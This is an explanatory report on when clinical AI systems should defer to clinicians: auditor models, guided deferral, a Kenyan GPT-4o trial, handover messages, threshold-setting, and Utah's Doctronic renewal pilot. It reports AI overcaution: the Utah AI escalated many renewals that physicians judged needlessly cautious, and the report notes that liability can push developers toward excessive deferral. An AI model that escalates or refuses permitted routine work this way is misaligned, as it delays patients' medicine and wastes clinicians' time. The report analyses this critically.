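*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated clinicians in two US emergency departments. Its models, built from decision trees, predicted whether an arriving patient would need intensive care or die, and whether a departing patient would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that seemed likely to be wrong or uncertain.

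The simulated clinicians started from the decisions in the hospital records and changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always changed it for certain patients, such as older people and those on many drugs, and 20% of the time for other patients. When the auditor hid a prediction, they kept the original decision.

The next table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well decisions rank patients by risk. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

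| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the model and did harm when the model was better. For discharges from Beth Israel, the clinicians would have done best with no model. With these tree-based models, hiding predictions often produced smaller differences in error rates by race, age and sex than showing all of them.

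These comparisons are useful for rejecting a bad auditor before anyone tries it on patients. They can't show the effect of withholding a prediction, because the simulated clinicians don't react to it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real clinicians might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or might learn that the system hides its bad predictions and start to trust the visible ones too much.

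The respiratory failure experiment offers a little evidence on how clinicians use the visible predictions. For the conditions the model mostly got right, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction, and 83% when the system hid the bad ones. So clinicians didn't ignore the visible predictions. But those predictions were 91% accurate, so the experiment hardly tested whether clinicians would follow a wrong prediction that the system failed to hide.

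### Passing on the model's reasoning

A deferral can also include some of the model's reasoning. Strong, Men and Noble designed the guided deferral system in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* to do this for reports of spinal scans. The system labels each finding present or absent by averaging the model's stated probability that it is present with the hidden-state classifier's estimate. If these are 60% and 20%, the mean is 40%, and the system labels the finding absent.

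The system decides which cases to defer by measuring how far an estimate $\hat p$ is from an even chance, using $2|\hat p - 0.5|$, where 0 means complete uncertainty and 1 means certainty. In their pilot study, the researchers classified cases with the combined estimate but chose which to defer with the classifier's estimate alone, which scores 0.6 in this example. This did slightly better than using the classifier's estimate for both, but only when the system deferred fewer than 5% of cases.

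The person who receives a deferred case can see the model's stated probability that the finding is present, along with its best reason for and best reason against. Giving both reasons should discourage the reader from simply accepting the model's output. But in the example, the stated probability is 60% while the system's label is "absent". A designer would have to resolve such contradictions before showing the guidance to anyone.

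Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none specialists in spinal disorders, took part in the pilot. Each judged the 30 cases the system was least certain about, giving their own answer first. If it matched the model's, they moved on. Otherwise, they read the guidance and could then change their answer.

Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong. Strong and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

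A hypothetical example shows how a participant can end up more accurate than the model. Suppose she and the model agree on 20 of the 30 cases, and 16 of those shared answers are right. Of the 10 disagreements, the model is right in six and she is right in four, so she starts with 20 right answers and the model has 22. If, after seeing the guidance, she corrects five of her six wrong answers in these disagreements but abandons one of her four right ones, she finishes with 24. The four shared mistakes remain because she never sees guidance for them.

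The pilot can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed. Anyone who hears that a second reader disagrees may look again and find a mistake. A comparison group that learned only of the disagreement would have shown whether the written guidance added anything.

The participants also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which gave them some protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A clinic that puts the guidance at the top of a deferred message would lose that protection. Strong and colleagues say clinicians would need training about anchoring and about the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

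Anchoring is especially dangerous in deferred cases because the model is more often wrong in them. Suppose that among 100 deferred messages, the model is right and the prescriber wrong in 8, while the model is wrong and the prescriber right in 40. If seeing the model's draft leads the prescriber to correct half of the 8, she gains four right answers. If it also misleads her in one in ten of the 40, she loses four. The draft would help overall only if it were more than five times as likely to change her answer when it is right as when it is wrong.

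A clinic can estimate these numbers by having prescribers answer a sample of deferred messages before they see the hidden drafts. If the model is nearly as accurate as the prescribers on those messages, the guidance is more likely to help. But answering separately and then comparing takes prescribers longer, so deferral saves less labour.

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, propose replacing deferral with guidance, so that a person decides every case with the help of text from a model. They had not yet evaluated the quality of that text, and Strong and colleagues object that such a system leaves people with all the work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so designers cannot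 assume that combining them will improve decisions. People sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little.

### When clinicians overrule a language model

In a trial of GPT-4o at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, the larger problem may have been that clinicians relied on the model too little. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model read what the officer typed into the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer could ignore. Red meant a critical concern.

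Six Kenyan family physicians formed an expert panel, which reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions on whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of the cases.

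The model raises an alert when it detects a possible serious mistake by the clinician, whereas it defers when it has low confidence in its own answer. Its advice should be better when it raises an alert, so the panel's high ratings don't mean that a model's hidden drafts would be good. Red alerts also select consultations where something may have gone wrong, so the officers' overall error rate was probably much lower than one might infer from these ratings.

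The ratings do give a reason not to treat the clinician's decision as the right answer. The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified, and at least 521 of those were among the 805 that departed from the advice, since only 195 decisions followed it fully. An evaluation that used the officers' final decisions as its reference would have marked much of this advice wrong. A clinic would have the same problem if it compared the model's hidden drafts with clinicians' replies to deferred messages. It should have a second clinician, who doesn't know which answer came from the model, judge at least some of the disagreements.

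The panel can be wrong too. An officer who could see the patient may have ignored the advice for a good reason that was never recorded. Calling the advice sound may also have made the physicians harsher on officers who ignored it.

The trial also did not find a clear benefit for patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers were also free to ignore the model, which may have weakened any effect. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations judged that the officers who used the model wrote better notes and treatment plans.

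### What a handover message should contain

A message that only announces the deferral leaves the clinician to work out what is still undecided. For the woman with nerve pain, suppose the system has found a recent creatinine of 2.0. A better handover might read:

> **A clinician needs to decide the dose today.** The system has not recommended a dose or confirmed that the current dose is safe. The patient takes gabapentin 900 mg a day and asks about 1,800 mg. Her creatinine was 2.0 mg/dL on 2 October (estimated clearance 25 mL/min). The label range at that clearance is 200–700 mg a day. It is not known whether she is drowsy or dizzy, or whether her kidney function is stable. She has been told not to raise the dose while she waits.

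This message puts the open decision first and states that the lack of an answer from the model should not reassure the clinician. She can check every fact in it against the record or the label. The label range does make her more likely to choose a lower dose, which would be the wrong direction if the blood result belonged to another patient. But she can find that mix-up more easily than a mistake in a bare recommendation of "600 mg".

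Researchers have tested only a few of these elements, and none of the studies above tested a complete handover for a deferred portal message.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Notice that the model has deferred | In the respiratory failure cases, a short notice went with less needless treatment than wrong predictions did, but not with fewer missed treatments |
| Statement that silence doesn't mean "no problem" | Clinicians confirmed this in a quiz beforehand; nobody compared them with clinicians who took no quiz |
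| Reasons for and against a finding | Helped 20 non-specialists who had already answered and disagreed with the model |
| The model's own answer | Lowered clinicians' accuracy when it was wrong and raised it when it was right |
| Decision needed, dated facts, what is unknown, urgency, what the patient has heard | Not tested in these studies |

Most of the untested elements are ordinary information that a prescriber would otherwise have to look up, so a clinic has good reason to include them anyway. It should be more careful with the model's own answer. Unless local evidence shows that the answer helps in deferred cases, the system can hide it until the clinician has recorded a decision, then show it if the two differ.

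The length of the message also matters, because the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work found its long notes demanding. If a message includes everything the system retrieved, the clinician could miss the one blood result that determines the dose.

A clinic can compare two wordings by assigning them to deferred messages at random and having an independent clinician judge the replies. It should count missed and needless treatment separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in missed treatment as large as 31% versus 42%, it would need about 300 messages per wording from patients who needed a change in treatment. If one in five deferred messages comes from such a patient and the clinic defers 60 messages a day, the comparison would take about 50 working days, or longer if the same few clinicians answer them all.

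## Who should set the thresholds

A clinic can learn from an audit that its model gets 2% of dosing replies wrong, but not whether 2% is acceptable. Setting a threshold requires measuring how often the model is wrong and judging how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless review. An analyst can measure the error rate, but the judgement depends on values, so somebody needs the authority to make it.

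### One model, two defensible thresholds

Suppose a model reads 1,000 portal messages about new symptoms and makes a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance that each patient has a serious illness. The figures in this example are invented.

| Estimated chance of serious illness | Messages | Patients with a serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 |
| 4% | 150 | 6 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 |

Under the cost rule, a clinic that considers a missed illness ten times as bad as a needless review should have its model defer a message when the chance of illness is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a clinic that considers a missed illness 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

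| | Threshold of 9% | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a clinician reviews | 50 | 200 |
| Needless reviews | 30 | 174 |
| Missed illnesses | 10 | 4 |

The lower threshold catches six more illnesses but causes 144 more needless reviews, or 24 for each additional illness caught. A clinic with one nurse and a long waiting list could reasonably refuse a trade-off that a clinic with spare staff might reasonably accept. The two clinics agree on every figure in both tables, so more data about the model wouldn't settle their disagreement.

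Even the measurement involves choices. Somebody has to decide which illnesses count as serious, and whether an answer counts as wrong if a doctor would have wanted another blood test first. Some of the methods that Kompa and colleagues review also require the designer to choose both a limit on the error rate and a probability of staying within it.

### Developers, clinics, clinicians and regulators

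A developer has usually tested its model on more cases than any one clinic will see. This matters to a small practice, which may struggle to label enough cases of its own. But the developer doesn't know how long the practice's queue is or how often its prescribers make mistakes, and both affect the right threshold. The developer also sells the model partly on the labour it saves, so it has an incentive to choose thresholds that send fewer cases to clinicians.

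Users may also be unable to see the value judgement behind a threshold built into the software. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label showing how a tool behaves on test cases where the right decision depends on values. Before buying a tool, a hospital could see from the label, for example, that the tool matches what most insurers would choose but not what most patients would. The hospital would still have to decide whose choices should count.

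The hospital or clinic can measure its own queue and prescribers' errors, and it is responsible for the patients who wait as well as those who get an answer. But it has a conflict of interest, because it benefits when the model answers more questions. If the manager who pays the prescribers can also loosen the threshold, loosening it is the easiest way to clear a backlog.

The treating clinician knows the patient and can see that a dose safe for most people would be dangerous for this one. But she can't set the threshold case by case without reading the messages the model answers, and the system is supposed to spare her that work. Each clinician could have a personal threshold instead, but clinicians differ widely in their caution, as the physicians who marked the German flashcard answers did.

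A regulator earns nothing when the model answers more messages, and it can publish its reasons and set a minimum standard for every clinic. A professional body can add clinical knowledge. But both are removed from the messages that individual clinicians receive, and a single threshold for all of medicine would probably be too strict for vitamins or too lax for anticoagulants. Both also have interests of their own. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the head of the state's Department of Commerce names supporting entrepreneurs as one aim of a pilot that her department supervises. Doctors' organisations represent people whose work the software might replace.

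### Should patients' own values decide?

The patient bears the harm of a wrong answer and often the harm of a delay. In a *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values*, Birch and colleagues (2022) argue that her values should inform the decision. Stanford HAI's summary of the commentary explains that deciding whether to investigate a scan means choosing between the risk of an unnecessary procedure and the risk of missing a serious condition. Patients weigh these risks differently.

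Birch and colleagues' main example is breast cancer screening. Many models give a probability of cancer, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the clinic recalls a woman for more tests. If the programmer fixes it for everyone, the software's recommendations don't reflect what each woman cares about. Birch and colleagues would accept software that gives the clinician the probability and leaves the threshold to the clinician and the patient. They would also accept software that adjusts its recommendation to the patient's answers to a questionnaire, like those that financial advisers use to assess an investor's appetite for risk.

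Both alternatives keep a human reader. Birch and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms alone, and their own survey of US patient-advocacy groups found similar resistance. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

The commentary describes several difficulties. The wording of a questionnaire can change patients' answers, and many patients don't know that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them. Some patients have no preference, so someone else has to choose a default threshold for the software.

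Applying the argument to deferral instead of screening raises a bigger difficulty. When a woman is recalled for a biopsy because of a false alarm, she bears most of the harm herself. A deferred message also takes up a place in a queue, and when the queue is near its limit, other patients bear most of the added delay. A patient's tolerance for risk is a good reason to choose one gabapentin dose over another, since she will feel both the pain and the dizziness, but it is a weaker reason to give her more of the prescriber's time than other patients get.

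Showing the clinician the probability works for a mammogram that a clinician will read anyway, but not for a message that the model answers without involving a clinician.

A clinic can still let any patient ask for a person to reply. Patients who want more caution can then get it without having to set a numerical threshold. Confident patients may use this option most, so the clinic should check whether their requests make other patients wait longer.

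### How money and liability move a threshold

A company has reason to let the model answer to save labour, but it may also want the model to defer for fear of liability. Utah's pilot shows how strong these incentives could be. Doctronic, the startup that runs it, charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its terms of service limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

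If those were the only sums at stake, the company would gain from any renewal with less than a 2% chance of a successful claim. If damages could reach $200,000, it would gain only when that chance was below 0.002%, although the harm to the patient would be the same. This crude calculation leaves out running costs, reputation and the malpractice insurance that Doctronic has bought. Many harmed patients never make a claim, so even unlimited liability can leave a company too willing to answer.

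In May 2026, the Office proposed removing both the limit for renewals and a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should carry the usual liability for it.

Liability can also lead a developer to make its model defer too often. When the model sends doubtful cases to a clinic's own staff, the developer doesn't pay for their time, and much of the responsibility passes to the clinician who decides. The clinic could charge the developer for deferrals above an agreed share, but that would give the developer a new reason to have the model answer instead.

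### What current law assigns to whom

The main US and EU rules assign duties to developers and clinics, but they don't set a maximum error rate or a confidence threshold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Its guidance on clinical decision support limits the exemption to software for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. A model that replies directly to the woman with nerve pain would not qualify.

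For software that does count as a device, the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a manufacturer describe future changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what effects it expects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, which could include a new threshold, without a new application. The clinic has no formal part in this process.

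The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, here the clinic. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, the clinic must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

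These duties apply to high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. The provider has to declare its system's accuracy, but these articles don't specify a minimum.

Some laws require a clinician to make certain decisions. Under California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional makes the decision. A model must therefore defer every such refusal, however confident it is. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws also don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

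### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026) allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to grant a company temporary relief from existing rules. Companies negotiate the safeguards directly with the Office, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

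The agreement runs for 12 months. Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. It could not handle the gabapentin message, because the woman wants a higher dose and the drug isn't on the list.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It must escalate, Utah's term for defer, when:

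- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription, for instance with a different dose
- the information conflicts
- the patient may have a complication related to the drug
- the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Doctronic wrote these rules in its proposal, which the state attached to the agreement. The proposal gives no number for the safety thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce says in its reply to critics, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and that the pilot adopted many of them.

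The same proposal sets out how much physicians check:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients in total is little more than one per drug, too few to check the rules for any drug that patients seldom request. Becker's Hospital Review instead reports a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much larger test. The agreement names measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI but doesn't set the results needed to move to the next phase, and the state's reply requires only "consistent safety".

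TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every request. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they are:

| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87, because the physician thought it too cautious |

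The 87 cases are over-deferrals, and the 65 may be under-deferrals, though a doctor's wanting a blood result first doesn't show that the renewal would do harm. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so some of the 65 may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, gives no risk rating above "minor-to-moderate" for an earlier set of disagreements.

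If the AI performed the same way in Phase Three, a 5–10% sample would include only three to six of the 65. The others would reach the pharmacy without a physician's review, although a pharmacist could still object.

The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. In doing so, the Office made a value judgement on patients' behalf. Overcaution does little harm in Phase One, because a physician sees every request anyway. In Phase Three, each needless escalation would take extra physician time and could delay a patient's medicine.

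#### Who had a say

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had no part in the original decision and complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because physicians were still checking every renewal. It described the board's role as advisory and invited the board to help review the results.

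The American College of Physicians also opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) disputes that renewals are low-risk administrative work, because the patient may be overdue for laboratory tests or may have started a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. The 65 requests for more information give this objection some support.

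After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changes for specific drugs in its May memorandum. It proposed taking flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, off the list. It also proposed sending patients who take apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, to a physician if they report unusual bruising, have recently started aspirin or are about to have an invasive procedure. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposed that the company have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. Like the fixed creatinine rule for dosing questions, these triggers don't depend on the model's confidence.

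The Office also had to decide how much information the AI must retrieve. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not the patient's creatinine level. Requiring the full medical record, or else a free telehealth appointment, would make renewals safer but would shut out some patients. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and document the reason when they decline.

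The Office argued for this partly on the grounds that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. That argument is weak, because in the same memorandum the Office asks for current laboratory results for four drugs on the list. Its concern about access is more convincing, but it then has to weigh patients who would lose a renewal against patients who would get an unsafe one, and no measurement of the AI's accuracy can settle that.

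According to the state's slides, the pilot has since dropped one drug, clarified the process for others, and added third-party validation of the reported data. On 18 June, members of the Utah Medical Board discussed forming a working group to review such pilots (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). One member objected that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

### Sorting uses by their potential harm

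A risk-tiered proposal in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* (2026) would regulate each use of a language model according to the harm it could do. Clinicians would lead this oversight locally, with support from professional societies, while formal regulation is still being developed.

| Tier | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Appointment scheduling, general patient education | Local procedures, human sign-off before anything goes outside |
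| Moderate | Record summaries, drug interaction warnings | A clinician confirms the output before it affects care |
| High | Telehealth triage, automated replies to portal messages about care plans | Formal validation, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing | Regulatory approval, safety trials, consent, live human override, independent monitoring |

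A system that drafts gabapentin advice for a prescriber to confirm would probably be in the moderate tier. The same system would be in the high tier if it sent routine replies itself, and arguably in the critical tier if it approved a new dose. The tiers are useful because a clinic can apply them before it has any data on the model's errors. They use no formal probability score, so a clinic can use them to decide which thresholds need closer oversight, but not to choose the thresholds themselves.

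Utah's pilot meets some of the conditions for the critical tier. Patients consent, and they or a pharmacist can call in a physician. But the state granted a waiver before it had good evidence of safety, which the pilot is supposed to provide, and started the independent evaluation only after the launch. The proposal strongly discourages routine use in those circumstances. Utah could fairly say that Phase One is a supervised pilot rather than routine use, but this is less true of Phase Three.

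Utah's drug-by-drug rules separate different risks better than the tiers do. Utah's list includes both vitamin C and apixaban, and renewing either would count as autonomous prescribing under the tiers.

### Dividing the authority

No single candidate has both the knowledge and the right incentives to set the whole threshold, but a clinic can divide the decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence | Record |
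|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases always go to a clinician | Regulator, advised by professional bodies | Known harms and incident reports | Published rule with reasons |
| How many deferrals one error is worth | Clinic committee that includes clinicians and patients | Errors and deferrals at several cut-offs | The agreed ratio and any dissent |
| The cut-off that follows from the ratio | The clinic's analysts | Labelled local cases | Test results, model and prompt versions |
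| Tightening in an emergency | Any clinician on duty | A plausible suspicion of harm | Log entry and a review within a week |
| Loosening | The committee | New labelled cases, checked by someone who doesn't gain from the saved labour | Old and new values, with the expected errors and deferrals |
| Having a person handle a message | The patient | None | Note in her record |

The developer would supply its own test results, make the cut-off adjustable, and warn the clinic before changing the model. It could also limit how far clinics can loosen the cut-off.

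Tightening the cut-off should be quicker than loosening it, because people notice sooner when it is too strict. The queue grows within hours, whereas patients who get wrong answers because the cut-off is too loose may never discover the errors. A long queue can also harm patients, so an emergency change should lapse after a week unless the committee confirms it.

Utah has part of such a system. The agreement allows the Office's director to amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The May memorandum is a good example of a regulator giving reasons. The weak point is that the safety thresholds have no numbers, and the proposal provides for regular updates to "safety parameters", so Doctronic could arguably change when its AI escalates without amending the agreement. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted by TechTarget, warns of this kind of scope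 creep, in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Utah could fix this by writing the current thresholds into the agreement and requiring approval for any change.

For the clinic whose model did badly on messages from patients with kidney disease, an entry in the log might read:

> **Threshold change, 7 October 2026.** All dosing messages from patients with kidney disease now go to a prescriber. Until today, the model answered those it scored at 0.94 or above. It made 6 errors in 60 answers, and the limit is 2%. Per 1,000 messages, the change should add 60 deferrals and prevent up to 6 errors. That is about 10 deferrals for each error avoided, and the committee accepts up to 20. The model and prompt are unchanged. The full committee, including both patient members, approved the change and will review it next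 on 7 January 2027.

People can challenge the ratio of 20 or repeat the test without having to do both.
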